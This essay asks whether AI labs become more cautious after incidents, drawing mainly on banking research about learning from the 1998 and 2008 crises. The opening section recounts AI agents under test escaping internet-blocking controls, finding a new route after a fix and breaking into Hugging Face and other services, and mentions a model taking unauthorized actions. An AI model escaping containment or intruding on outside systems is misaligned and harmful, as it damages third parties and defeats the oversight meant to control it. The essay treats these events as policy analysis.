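# Whether organisational memory of past incidents makes AI labs more cautious

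## The question, and why banks are used to study it

Organisational memory is what an organisation retains from past events in its people, rules, tools and records, and can use in later decisions. Economists have looked for its effects in banks by checking whether a bank that once nearly failed behaves differently years later. The same question now arises for frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whose AI models are among the most capable.

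In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It paused part of its training and wrote stricter rules. A regulator or insurer might want to know whether, in the summer of 2028, OpenAI will be more careful than it was before the break-in, about as careful, or less careful.

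Staff who have spent weeks cleaning up after a break-in learn from it, and may refuse risks they would once have accepted. But the company will probably still have close rivals and impatient customers in 2028, and if those pressures influenced its choices before the incident, they can do so again. The company could even become less careful if managers conclude, from having come through the summer intact, that their safeguards were good enough.

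### Terms

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system, or the company running it, caused harm or broke a boundary it should have kept. At a bus company, an incident might be a driver scraping a parked car. A *near-miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, whether through luck or a safeguard, as when the driver brakes a metre short of a child. An event can be both. For example, if a model escapes its test environment and engineers stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers, it has broken a boundary and narrowly missed doing harm.

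Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that no consensus definition of an AI incident existed as of July 2025. They count near-misses as incidents, a choice that affects comparisons between labs. A lab that logs every near-miss will look more accident-prone than one that logs only harm, though it may well be more careful.

In the bus company, organisational memory is both the line on the route sheet that warns new drivers to slow down by the school and the older driver's knowledge of why the line is there. The word "memory" is a figure of speech for what a company's staff know and what its files record, and the company can lose either.

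*Risk culture* means the shared habits and norms that determine how much risk an organisation's staff take and report. For example, drivers at one depot might report soft brakes at once, while drivers at another finish their shift first. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, applies a similar idea to financial firms in its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2014), which concerns a firm's norms, attitudes and behaviours towards risk. The FSB regards weaknesses in these as a root cause of the global financial crisis.

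*Restraint* is a cautious act that involves a sacrifice, such as pausing training, withholding a model or delaying a release. The bus company shows restraint when it keeps its buses in the garage on an icy morning and loses the fares. A *safety disposition* is a lab's lasting tendency to accept losses or delay to reduce risk. A bus company with this disposition keeps its buses off icy roads every winter, even when nobody has crashed for years and a competitor's buses are running.

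### What a frontier lab does

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes building a model as a series of overlapping stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model a huge amount of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises others. A *training run* is one pre-training or post-training job from start to finish. Pausing a run means stopping it partway through, and holding a planned run means not starting it. Either way, the lab falls behind schedule while the chips sit idle or do other work.

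Staff also test the model, sometimes with safeguards lowered to see everything it can do, as OpenAI did in July. The lab may then use the model internally, release it to customers, or both. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff made heavy use of a model the company had no plans to release, for coding and generating data among other things. Holding back a release therefore protects the public from misuse of the product but does nothing about what the model might do inside the lab. The model behind most of the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

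A *safety framework* is a lab's published set of rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and its highest level of cyber capability is "Critical". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach that level. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework had committed OpenAI to pause development in such a case. Writing such a rule early lets staff decide what they will do before they face the downsides of doing it.

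### Repairs, cautious acts and changes of disposition

After an incident, an outsider can easily mistake a repair for caution, or one cautious act for a change in how the company behaves. In July, OpenAI repaired a fault it knew about but went on taking the same kind of risk. On 5 July, two weeks before the company discovered the break-in, its security staff were dealing with an outage in an internal software service that AI agents (models working through tasks with tools) had overloaded. They closed a known security hole, removed exposed credentials and had rebuilt the service by 8 July. Testing restarted, and that same day the agents found another way onto the internet. Within days they were inside Hugging Face's servers.

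Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it went further and stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. This was restraint, because it delayed the company's work, cost it money, and lowered the risk from faults that nobody had yet found. But a company can pause once, while the public is watching, and then go back to its old pace.

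A change of disposition would show in the choices managers make long after an incident, when it has left the news but caution is as burdensome as before. One of OpenAI's new rules could reflect such a change. It requires automated monitoring whenever the company's stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests, and OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Because the overhead recurs with every run, there will always be a reason to reduce the monitoring. Whether the rule is still fully in force in 2028 will be better evidence about disposition than the two-week pause.

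It is also hard to know what caused a given act of restraint. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini, and the Astra finding had arrived in the same few weeks. The causes of two decisions at Anthropic are easier to distinguish. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026 after incidents of its own, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In November it delayed the pre-training of its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted this decision. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining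 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he also called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

So one company held back twice in a few months, once after incidents and once, by its own account, without any. A list of pauses that followed incidents is not enough to show that incidents make labs cautious, because some of those pauses might have happened anyway. The companies' own explanations don't settle the question either, because a lab has an interest in presenting its caution as foresight and outsiders have little to check that against.

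### What banks offer, and where the comparison strains

Banks are useful to study because there are many of them, so a researcher can compare those that went through a bad experience with those that did not. They face repeated shocks, such as the worldwide crisis that Russia's default set off in August 1998 and the one that began in 2007. American banks file regular accounts with their regulators whether or not the news is good, and listed banks have a share price every trading day. Banks also fail, and each failure leaves a dated record.

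Banking also has a standard measure of caution, the equity ratio, which is the owners' money in the bank divided by its total assets. A bank with $100 of assets and $8 of equity can lose $8 before its depositors and lenders are exposed, twice as much as it could with $4 of equity. Economists can track this ratio over decades, along with the share of loans that go bad. Even differences in culture can show up in such data. Using loan records, Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila (2023), in *Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, found that banks with an aggressively competitive culture approved more loans, lent to weaker borrowers on looser terms, and later lost more.

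Two findings about banks frame the question about AI labs. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) found that the American banks whose shares did worst in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again, and were more likely to fail, in the crisis that began in 2007. *Does a Bank's History Affect Its Risk-Taking?* (Bouwman and Malmendier, 2015) found that banks that had survived a period with too little capital tended in later years to hold more capital and take less risk. These findings suggest different answers but don't directly contradict each other, because the first concerns how banks fare in a crisis and the second concerns how they operate in the years after coming close to failure.

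Fahlenbrach and colleagues also named the competing explanations. The *learning hypothesis* holds that a firm badly hurt in one crisis changes and does better in the next. The *business model hypothesis* holds that lasting features of how a firm makes money leave it vulnerable, so the next crisis hurts it again. They tested both against a third possibility, that every crisis is unique and a firm's performance in one does not predict its performance in the next. Applied to AI, the learning hypothesis implies that a lab that has had a serious incident is safer than its record suggests, while the business model hypothesis implies that it is riskier. Risk culture is compatible with either hypothesis, because a bank may change its culture after a crisis or keep the culture that made it vulnerable. The published version, *This Time Is the Same* (2012), attributes part of the result to persistent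 risk culture.

The comparison between banks and AI labs is imperfect in several ways. The most basic problem is that there are only a dozen or so labs, so one unusual company can create or hide a pattern. Their histories are also short. Bouwman and Malmendier measured banks' risk-taking 10 to 25 years after the bad experience, whereas *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) puts Anthropic's whole record at six years.

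AI also changes faster than lending does. A bank that learned in 1998 not to depend on short-term borrowing could have applied the same lesson in 2007. But after a lab learns how one model escaped a test environment, the next model may escape in a way the first could not have. OpenAI warned that future incidents may not resemble the one in July. More broadly, Bengio and colleagues say that AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about the risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess.

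AI safety also has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. In a foreword to the Bengio report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the world's risk management frameworks immature and short of quantitative benchmarks. A lab's closest equivalent is a capability threshold in its safety framework, which shows outsiders when the lab should act but gives no running measure of how much margin it keeps. AI labs also disclose less than banks do. Wei and Heim found that, as of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. Much of what outsiders know about the July incident comes from what OpenAI, Hugging Face and the investigators chose to publish.

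The most important difference may be who is harmed. When a bank lends badly, its own shareholders lose first, although the damage can spread far beyond them, as it did after 2007. In July 2026 the agents broke into Hugging Face and, by Forlini's account, four other outside services, while OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or on its products. The incident did delay OpenAI's research and lead to an investigation, for which experts consulted by Fortune estimated computing costs of $4 million to $15 million. But OpenAI was not close to failing, whereas the cautious banks in Bouwman and Malmendier's study had survived a threat to their existence. If firms become cautious because they fear failure, an incident that mostly harms others may have much less effect on them.

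### From the event to the outside response

For a past event to make a company more careful, several things have to go right in turn. The bus company's near-miss shows the sequence:

1. *Event.* A driver brakes a metre short of a child outside a school.
2. *Interpretation.* The depot manager decides what it meant: an alert driver with good brakes, or a timetable that makes drivers hurry.
3. *Storage.* Somebody builds the lesson into the timetable or the route sheet. Otherwise it stays in the driver's head and leaves when the driver does.
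4. *Decision.* A year later passengers complain that the buses are slow, and the manager has to choose whether to keep the slower timetable.
5. *Outside response.* Passengers, insurers and the city that pays for the route either accept the slower service or turn to a rival, and so change what caution will cost the next time.

A break at any link in the chain looks much the same from outside, because the company carries on as it did before the incident. But the remedy depends on which link broke. Better records will help a company whose staff have forgotten the lesson, but not one whose managers remember it and have decided that they cannot afford to act on it.

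Bank researchers mostly see the event and the firm's later risk-taking, and have to infer what happened in between. Bouwman and Malmendier describe their evidence only as "suggestive of institutional memory". The position is nearly the reverse for AI labs. OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its staff noticed before the July break-in, who did not hear about it and which rules the company changed afterwards, but nobody can yet observe how the company behaves several years later.

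## Why the banks hurt in 1998 were hurt again in 2008

On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, stopped supporting the rouble and suspended payments to foreign creditors. Many investors had bet that this would never happen, because they expected the International Monetary Fund and Western governments to step in. Those who had borrowed to make the bet now needed cash, so they sold whatever they could, including securities unrelated to Russia. The sales pushed prices down, which caused losses for other investors, and some of them had to sell too.

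The best-known casualty was Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that started 1998 with about $5 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, and lost 44% of its capital in August. Large banks had lent to the fund and traded with it, so in September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for 14 of them to invest about $3.6 billion in it. Citigroup and Chase Manhattan each lost roughly half their market value within two months of Russia's default. Robert Rubin, then the US Treasury secretary, called the crisis the worst in fifty years.

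The 1998 crisis was short. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates, and the average bank's shares rose 18% in the six months after their lowest point. The crisis that began in 2007 followed a similar course on a much larger scale, with losses on supposedly safe securities, forced sales and a shortage of willing lenders. A bank that had changed its practices after 1998 could therefore have benefited.

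### The test

Fahlenbrach and colleagues started with every listed US financial firm that existed in July 1998 and still did at the end of 2006. They removed businesses such as investment advisers and payment processors, which left 347 firms. Most were small regional banks, and the median firm had $2 billion of assets, but the sample also included Citigroup, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. Where two banks had merged, the researchers used the acquirer's share price for 1998.

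They then ran a regression, a calculation that finds the straight-line relationship that best fits the data:

*return 2007–08 = a + b × (return 1998) + c × (rebound 1998) + controls + error*

- *Return 2007–08* is the bank's annualised share return from July 2007 to December 2008. If a bank left the stock market early, the authors treated the proceeds as cash.
- *Return 1998* is the share return from 3 August 1998 to the bank's lowest price that year, which came about 50 trading days later on average.
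- *Rebound 1998* is the return over the six months after that low.
- The *controls* are features that might explain the later losses by themselves. They include the bank's size, its share return in 2006, the book value of its equity relative to its market value, and its leverage, meaning its assets relative to the market value of its equity. Another is beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market.
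- *a* is a constant, and *error* is whatever the other terms fail to explain.

The important number is *b*. If banks with the worst losses in 1998 had learned more than the rest, they should have done comparatively well in 2008, and *b* would be negative. If the business model hypothesis is right, *b* should be positive. If every crisis is unique, *b* should be close to zero.

With the 1998 return as the only explanatory variable, its coefficient was 0.655. Each percentage point of equity value lost in 1998 was associated with a further loss of about 0.66 percentage points per year in the later crisis. The equation gives a later loss of about 24% a year for a bank whose shares fell 16% in 1998, and about 37% a year for one whose shares fell 36%. The article that Fahlenbrach and colleagues published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012 has the same sample size and the same 0.66-point figure.

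| Banks compared | Extra annual loss in 2007–08 per 10 points lost in 1998 | Number of banks |
|---|---|---|
| All, using the 1998 return alone | 6.6 points | 347 |
| All, with rebound and controls | 4.9 points | 345 |
| Investment banks excluded, with rebound and controls | 4.4 points | 318 |
| Larger half, with rebound and controls | 8.9 points | 172 |
| Smaller half, with rebound and controls | 1.8 points (statistically indistinguishable from zero) | 173 |

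The tendency for banks hurt in 1998 to be hurt again in 2008 comes almost entirely from the larger half of the banks, although both halves lost about 26% on average in 1998. Large organisations may be harder to change. Big banks could also have seen less need to change because they expected a government rescue, but this explanation fits the data less well. The two halves were divided at only $2 billion of assets, far below the size at which a bank could count on being rescued, and the pattern was no stronger among banks with more than $50 billion.

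The worst performers also account for most of the result. Banks in the bottom fifth in 1998 later did 23 percentage points a year worse than those in the top fifth, or 17 points with controls. There was little reliable difference between the other four groups. If AI labs resemble banks in this, a very bad incident may help predict a lab's future, but there may be almost nothing to learn from ranking labs by their ordinary mishaps.

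Even for banks, returns in 1998 only weakly predicted returns in the next crisis. The 1998 return alone accounted for 6% of the variation in later returns, and the full set of variables for 16%. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found 51 banks in the worst third both times, compared with about 39, a ninth of the sample, expected by chance. More than half of the banks in the worst third in 1998 were therefore not in it in the next crisis.

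Banks with lower returns in 1998 were also more likely to fail in the later crisis. Of the 347 banks, 26 (7.5%) had failed by the end of 2009, meaning that regulators closed them, they filed for bankruptcy, an exchange delisted them, or they were sold for less than their last share price, as Bear Stearns was. A 1998 return 12.5 percentage points lower (one standard deviation) was associated with a failure probability 5 percentage points higher, roughly the difference between one bank in thirteen failing and one in eight. The estimate is based on only 26 failures, though it barely changed when investment banks were excluded.

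### Other explanations the authors checked

The repeated losses don't appear to come from the same chief executives making the same mistakes twice. In 43% of the banks, the chief executive of 2006 had already been in charge in 1998, but the link between the two crises was not reliably different at those banks. Individual bankers may still learn from a crisis. According to a summary from Singapore Management University, chief executives who had lived through the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s ran safer banks in 2008.

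Perhaps banks instead remembered the recovery better than the fall. Anyone who bought risky bonds at the bottom in 1998 made a lot of money, and a bank whose shares bounced back might have decided that nothing needed fixing. Banks with stronger rebounds did have worse returns in 2007–08, but the link faded after controlling for how far their shares had first fallen. The study concluded that the evidence did not support this explanation. Still, banks with strong rebounds had higher leverage in 2006, as one would expect if a quick recovery had reassured them.

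The same banks did badly in both crises, and this does not seem to be because their shares were poor investments at all times. Returns during a similar stretch of 1997 did not predict returns in 2007–08, and losses in 1998 did not predict returns from July 2005 to December 2006, when markets were calm. Whatever made these banks vulnerable did not show in their returns between crises, so good returns in those years were no sign that a bank had fixed the problem.

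Other checks weakened the result somewhat. Extending the later crisis to the end of 2009 shrank the effect by about a third. With a method less sensitive to extreme cases, the estimate for the whole sample was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards, though it remained significant without the investment banks. A few banks that did extremely badly probably make the overall pattern look stronger than it would among ordinary banks.

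### What the repeat losers had in common

The 51 banks that did badly in both crises had grown faster than other banks before each one. Their assets grew by about 17% a year from 2004 to 2006, against 10% at other banks, and by 21% against 15% before 1998. They also relied more on money that lenders could soon withdraw. In 2006, debt due within a year made up 18% of their liabilities, twice the share at other banks, and the gap had been wider in 1997. Their leverage was more than a third higher than at other banks in 2006. A VoxEU column by the same researchers adds that they had larger proprietary trading desks, which trade with the bank's own money.

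These features make a bank profitable in good years but fragile in bad ones. A bank that borrows for a month and lends for ten years earns the difference in interest, but only while lenders keep renewing its loans. Fahlenbrach and colleagues note that this strategy can still serve shareholders if the gains in good years outweigh the higher chance of failure. A bank may therefore remember a crisis and still choose not to change its strategy.

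Several bankers said they had learned from 1998. Lehman's chief executive, who had also run the firm in 1998, was quoted in March 2008 as saying "We learned a ton in '98", and Lehman went bankrupt that September. A Goldman Sachs executive had wanted since 1998 to end the firm's dependence on short-term funding, and in 2004 won permission to borrow for longer periods. A senior executive at Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank outside the sample, credited the bank's relatively good performance in the later crisis to its difficulties in 1998.

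Of these, only the Goldman story includes a specific decision that an outsider could have checked before the next crisis, and that decision took six years to reach. The Credit Suisse executive was explaining a success after the event. Lehman's chief executive may have been sincere, but his statement would not have helped anyone tell Lehman from a safer bank. Likewise, the useful part of an AI lab's statement about what an incident taught it is whatever the statement commits the lab to do.

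"This Time Is the Same" found that banks with larger losses in 1998 had higher leverage in 2006 and had grown faster in the preceding three years, the reverse of what a general turn to caution would produce. The paper could not rule out that some banks responded to 1998 by buying assets that looked safer but turned out to be dangerous, because nobody has a good way to measure how risky an asset seemed before a crisis. Highly rated mortgage securities fit that description.

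Another problem with reading the result as proof that banks don't learn is that a bank can learn and still be more vulnerable than others. Suppose every badly hit bank had started with twice the risk of its neighbours and cut that risk by a quarter after 1998. Each would have learned something and still have lost more in 2008. A positive *b* measures the vulnerability that remained, and there is no way to know how large *b* would have been if no bank had learned.

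### Culture or business model

People often summarise the study as showing that risk culture persists. TEPAV, a Turkish think tank, reported that risk culture had not changed after 1998. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, suggested that the 1998 result probably reflected firm culture, risk tolerance and management style. It used this to argue against rescuing banks, because rescues allow dysfunctional cultures to survive.

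According to Tulane University's *Research Notes*, the study's findings fit a lasting risk culture, lasting features of how the bank does business, or both. The 2011 working paper called the favoured explanation the business model hypothesis. The 2012 article renamed it the risk culture hypothesis without any new measurement of culture, and the definition still covered both. The study used share prices and accounts, which can look the same for different reasons. One bank may borrow short-term because its managers enjoy risk, another because it has few branches and cannot attract enough deposits.

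The traits these banks shared do not fully explain why they were hurt in both crises. Adding short-term funding to the regression left the effect of the 1998 return unchanged, and adding asset growth reduced it by about a quarter. The remaining effect could reflect culture, but it could equally reflect some unmeasured feature of the business, such as which borrowers the bank served or how much it lent in one region.

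Later work has not always separated risk culture from business model. Bui, Fang and Lin (2018), in *The influence of risk culture on firm returns in times of crisis*, studied American companies outside finance during the dot-com crash and the crisis of 2007–09, and found that risk culture was the most important predictor of how a firm performed. But they measured risk culture by the firm's business model, so their result cannot show which of the two mattered.

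The loan study by Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila (2018) comes closer to separating culture from other explanations. They concluded that differences in business model, chief executive pay and chief executives' personal characteristics could not explain why banks with an aggressively competitive culture made riskier loans. Banks whose culture stressed control and safety lent more carefully. They used the 1998 crisis as an external shock to help establish that culture affected lending and was not merely correlated with it. This is good evidence that culture has an effect of its own, but it does not show that culture is why the same banks lost money in both crises.

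The remedy depends on whether the problem is a bank's business model or its culture. A regulator worried about a bank's funding can limit short-term borrowing, but one worried about its culture has to look at whom the bank promotes and how it treats staff who object to a deal. For an AI lab, the business model would include its need for frequent releases to pay for chips, and the culture would include whether an engineer who stops a training run is thanked or blamed.

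### Founders and later risk

A company's lasting attitude to risk may date from its founding. In *Founding Teams as Carriers of Competing Logics*, Almandoz (2014) studied 225 local American banks founded between 2006 and 2009 and interviewed 73 of their founders. He distinguished founders with careers in finance, who tended to see the bank as an investment, from those active in community associations such as the Red Cross, who tended to see it as a service to the town.

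Almandoz measured risk by a bank's use of brokered deposits, which come through outside brokers instead of from the bank's own customers. These deposits let a bank grow quickly but can disappear in a downturn. According to IESE's *Risk-taking by banks* (2015), a summary from Almandoz's business school, teams with more financiers used more of these deposits, and teams with more community ties used fewer. The effect was stronger in a team of twelve than in a team of seven, perhaps because people in larger groups feel less personally accountable and act more as others expect of someone with their background.

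The founders did not join at random, though. People who plan to build a bank quickly and sell it will look for partners with financial experience, so the plan may explain both the team and the deposits. The study is evidence that founders influence a bank's early choices, but the banks were only a few years old, so it doesn't show whether that influence lasts after the founders leave or the bank takes a serious loss. Most frontier labs are still young enough that the early years are the relevant comparison.

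### The banks that disappeared

The 1998 study includes only banks that existed both in July 1998 and at the end of 2006. It leaves out banks that failed or were sold in between, which creates a risk of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from firms that lasted long enough to be observed.

The absence of banks that disappeared before 2006 could bias the estimate either way. If the most reckless banks of 1998 had collapsed by then, the sample excluded those most likely to repeat their losses, and the true persistence was stronger than estimated. But some owners may have been frightened by their losses in 1998 and sold to a more cautious bank. That would be a kind of learning, but the study could not record it because the authors kept only the buyer's history. When they restricted the sample to the 288 banks with the same name in both years, the results hardly changed.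 This makes it less likely that mergers distorted the figures for the remaining banks, but the restricted sample still leaves out the banks that disappeared.

Survivorship is a bigger problem in a study that suggests firms do learn. Tosun, Eshraghi and Muradoglu found that American firms exposed to the 2008 crisis had monthly share returns 95% higher during the Covid turmoil than firms without that exposure. They took this as evidence that firms learn from experience how to survive financially. But a firm had to survive 2008 to be on the stock market in 2020. The survivors may have been sturdier from the start, in which case they would have had higher returns even if they had learned nothing. The study also covers American firms generally, not banks specifically.

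### Later crises and other countries

Few researchers have directly repeated the 1998 test on newer shocks. Jiang (2023) examined the same question for 2008 and the pandemic in *Can Bank Performance During the 2008 Financial Crisis Explain Bank Performance*, a thesis at the Rotterdam School of Management.

The nearest equivalent study for the bank failures of 2023 uses banks' past profits instead of their past losses. In *Judging Banks' Risk by the Profits They Report*, Meiselman, Nagel and Purnanandam (2023) compared American banks in three crises: the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, the crisis of 2007–10, and the one that followed Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023. They compared each bank's return on equity (its profit divided by its owners' money) a year before the crisis with its share returns on the crisis's worst days. Banks with a return on equity one standard deviation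 higher tended to have share returns about 0.3 of a standard deviation lower on those days. The pattern held in each crisis separately, including 2023, which they added after finishing their first draft.

They also tested the warning signs that regulators had picked out after each crisis, and these worked much less well. Each sign was a strong predictor in its own crisis but not in the other two. For example, banks that earned a lot from sources other than interest did badly in 2007–10 but comparatively well in 2023. This raises doubts about Almandoz's measure, which uses brokered deposits, the warning sign of the 1980s.

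It also suggests how a bank could learn a lesson and still be hurt again. The bank stops doing whatever caused its last losses, but it still needs high profits, so it takes some other risk to earn them. A lab would be learning in the same narrow way if it closed the route its last model used to reach the internet but kept the schedule that left no time to look for other routes.

The best evidence for broader learning comes from the Nordic countries, which had a severe banking crisis in the early 1990s. Berglund and Mäkinen (2019), in *Do banks learn from financial crisis?*, compared banks in Finland, Norway and Sweden with other European banks from 1994 to 2010. The Nordic banks had better returns and were more stable in the 2008 crisis, even after adjusting for differences between the banks and their economies. Berglund and Mäkinen concluded that the Nordic banks had kept the lessons of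 the 1990s.

That comparison is between regions, whereas the American study compares banks within one country. Nordic governments and supervisors also went through the 1990s crisis, and they may deserve some of the credit for how the region's banks fared in 2008. The Nordic crisis also struck the whole domestic banking system, while most American banks' share prices fell in the autumn of 1998 and recovered by spring. Banks may need a more severe shock than that before they change.

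Mäkinen (2021), in *Does a financial crisis change a bank's exposure to risk?*, avoided the problem of comparing countries by studying only Russian banks. He compared the change in risk at the banks hit hardest by the 2008 crisis with the change at other Russian banks over the same period. The evidence fitted the learning hypothesis for solvency risk (the danger that losses will use up a bank's capital) but not for credit risk (the danger that borrowers will not repay).

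## How surviving a loss changes a bank's later risk-taking

Bouwman and Malmendier studied banks' accounts instead of their share prices, using Call Reports from 1984 to 2010. A Call Report is a financial statement that an American bank files with its regulators every quarter, listing what it owns, owes and earned, and how many of its borrowers have fallen behind. Thousands of small banks without listed shares file them too, so they cover far more of the industry than the 347 firms in the 1998 study.

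The researchers distinguished periods when a bank itself had too little capital from periods when other banks were failing at a high rate.

### What it means to run short of capital

A bank is undercapitalised when its capital, which is mostly its owners' money, falls below the regulatory minimum. In January 1989 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, adopted a minimum of 8% of risk-weighted assets and gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply (OCC, 2022). Risk-weighting counts business loans in full and government bonds at little or nothing, so a bank with $100 of business loans needs $8 of capital. If $3 of those loans go bad, the bank has about $5 left and must raise money from shareholders, sell assets or lend less.

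Researchers can define a bad experience in several ways. Jin, Liu and Nainar (2020), in *Organizational Memory and Bank Accounting Conservatism*, counted a bank as undercapitalised in any year when its total capital was below 8% or its core capital below 4%. They measured local trouble by the share of banks in the bank's state or county that failed that year, and by the failed banks' share of local bank assets. Malmendier (2016), in the lecture slides *Experience Effects*, mentions other ways to describe a bank's history, such as its founding year and its distance to default, which is how far its assets could fall in value before they no longer covered its debts.

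Running short of capital is usually more serious than a brief fall in the share price like the one most banks had in 1998.

### What the survivors did later

Banks that had survived a period of undercapitalisation later tended to have higher equity ratios. They also took less risk on three measures, which Bouwman and Malmendier observed 10 to 25 years after the bad period:

- *Net charge-offs* are the loans a bank has given up on, minus any money it later recovers from them.
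- *Non-performing loans* are loans whose borrowers have fallen seriously behind on payments.
- *Earnings volatility* is how much a bank's profit swings from one period to the next.

The long delay makes the result more interesting, because an undercapitalised bank has to rebuild its capital quickly, and a high equity ratio two years after a loss may show only that it obeyed its regulator. After ten years, most of the loans that caused the loss are off the books and many of the staff who made them have left.

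But the delay also limits which experiences the study could cover. Because the data span only 26 years, the researchers could observe a bank ten years after its trouble only if the trouble came by about 2000, and 25 years after only if it came at the very start. Much of the evidence therefore probably comes from one large wave of bank trouble in the 1980s and early 1990s. *Is This Time Different?* (Yu, 2017) reports that more than 1,600 insured banks closed or received official financial help in the 1980s. A habit that lasted after one long crisis might not follow from a different kind of shock.

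In slides from 2016, Malmendier called the 2015 paper a "preliminary discussion" and hoped for "well-identified results using a century of data". Well-identified results would separate the effect of the experience from other differences between the banks. By that standard, the paper establishes a pattern but not its cause.

A bank can also make its loans look safer than they are by being slow to admit that borrowers won't repay, but this probably doesn't explain the survivors' low charge-offs. Jin and colleagues studied American banks in 1997–2006 and 2010–2013 and found that those that had been undercapitalised recognised losses sooner and set aside more money for bad loans. Recognising losses sooner should, if anything, make a bank's reported problems look worse.

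### Banks that watched others fail

Bouwman and Malmendier report that seeing many other banks fail "stirs banks in the opposite direction", towards less capital and more risk. Jin and colleagues describe this finding more mildly, as showing that witnessing other banks' crises does not induce more careful lending. The difference is important because only the original, stronger claim implies that other banks' failures make a bank more dangerous than before.

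Jin and colleagues suggest that a bank that survives a crisis may become bolder because it overestimates its ability to survive crises. Another possible reason is that the survivor has fewer competitors, and customers of the failed banks need a new bank. In that case expansion could be sensible, although it would still add risk.

Jin and colleagues' own results on watching others fail point the other way. Banks in places with many failures recognised losses sooner and kept larger reserves against bad loans, much as banks with trouble of their own did. Senior bank executives surveyed by the researchers also said they had kept higher reserves after earlier downturns. But a bank can set aside more money for the loans it expects to go bad while also making riskier loans. The larger reserves show that banks noticed their neighbours' failures, but not that they changed the business they did.

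Private investors also seem to respond differently to their own losses than to other people's. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (2019) compared what three groups did with inherited investments: people who had lost money in banks that defaulted after the 2007–2009 crisis, people whose relatives had lost money, and people who lived where a bank had defaulted. Somebody who inherits shares has to sell them to reduce risk, so a sale is a deliberate act of caution, whereas somebody who never buys shares may not have got round to it. The results suggest that it was the investors' own losses that made them avoid risk.

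### Why survivors might be more cautious

The obvious explanation is that the banks learned. *Experience Effects in Finance* (Malmendier, 2021) reviews evidence that people who live through a financial shock behave differently for decades, even when they are experts who know the history of other periods. Recent experiences influence them more than old ones, but old ones still count. In her 2016 slides, Malmendier estimated that for someone aged 30, the year 2008 made up 8.9% of the experience shaping their view of shares a year later. This fell to 4% by age 40 and 2% by 60. An effect lasting 10 to 25 years is therefore plausible for a person, but not necessarily for a bank.

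The same slides estimated that the 2008 crash reduced the likelihood of owning shares by 10 percentage points for a 30-year-old and 5 points for a 60-year-old, because the crash made up more of the younger person's experience. If young firms respond similarly, an early incident could have an unusually large effect on a frontier lab. Jin and colleagues lacked the data to check this even for banks, so they assumed that young and old banks react alike.

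Learning from experience also tends to be narrow. People who have lived through poor share returns buy fewer shares, but the review found no sign that they also avoid bonds. A bank that nearly failed because of bad property loans might likewise keep relying on short-term funding.

Earthquakes provide a useful test of whether banks learn from losses, because banks' lending decisions don't cause them. *Understanding the Trembles of Nature* found that Californian banks with stronger earthquake experience had less exposure to real estate, held more equity and were more likely to lend to people with high incomes. It attributed these changes partly to how earthquakes affect local deposits and partly to a change in how the banks perceived risk. This supports the learning hypothesis, but banks near a fault also face a higher risk of future earthquakes, so some of their caution may be a response to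 that risk rather than to memory of past earthquakes.

Regulators could also have produced the pattern. When a bank runs short of capital, its regulator can restrict dividends, demand a recovery plan and inspect it more often. The rules also became stricter during the years Bouwman and Malmendier studied. The 8% capital minimum took full effect at the end of 1992, and a 1991 law required regulators to act early when a bank's capital ran low. These rules applied to every bank, but they forced the biggest changes on banks with too little capital. Regulators may also have watched banks with bad records more closely for years. This pressure explains higher capital more easily than it explains fewer bad loans a decade later, when the original orders would normally have expired.

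If supervisors were responsible for the banks' later caution, part of the memory would have been in the regulator's files. The public would have been just as well protected, but the result would apply poorly to AI labs, because they have no supervisor with comparable powers over their daily business.

Survivorship bias could also explain some of the pattern. Suppose four careful banks and six reckless ones run short of capital, and one careful bank and four reckless ones then fail. Three of the five survivors are careful, so the careful share has risen from 40% to 60% although no bank has changed its behaviour. If a researcher compared the survivors with the original ten, the banks would appear to have learned caution from their losses.

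One remedy for survivorship bias is to compare each surviving bank's risk-taking before and after its loss, since the failure of other banks does not by itself make a surviving bank safer than it was. The result still applies only to survivors, so a regulator who wants to know how near-failure affects banks in general also has to count those that learned nothing and closed.

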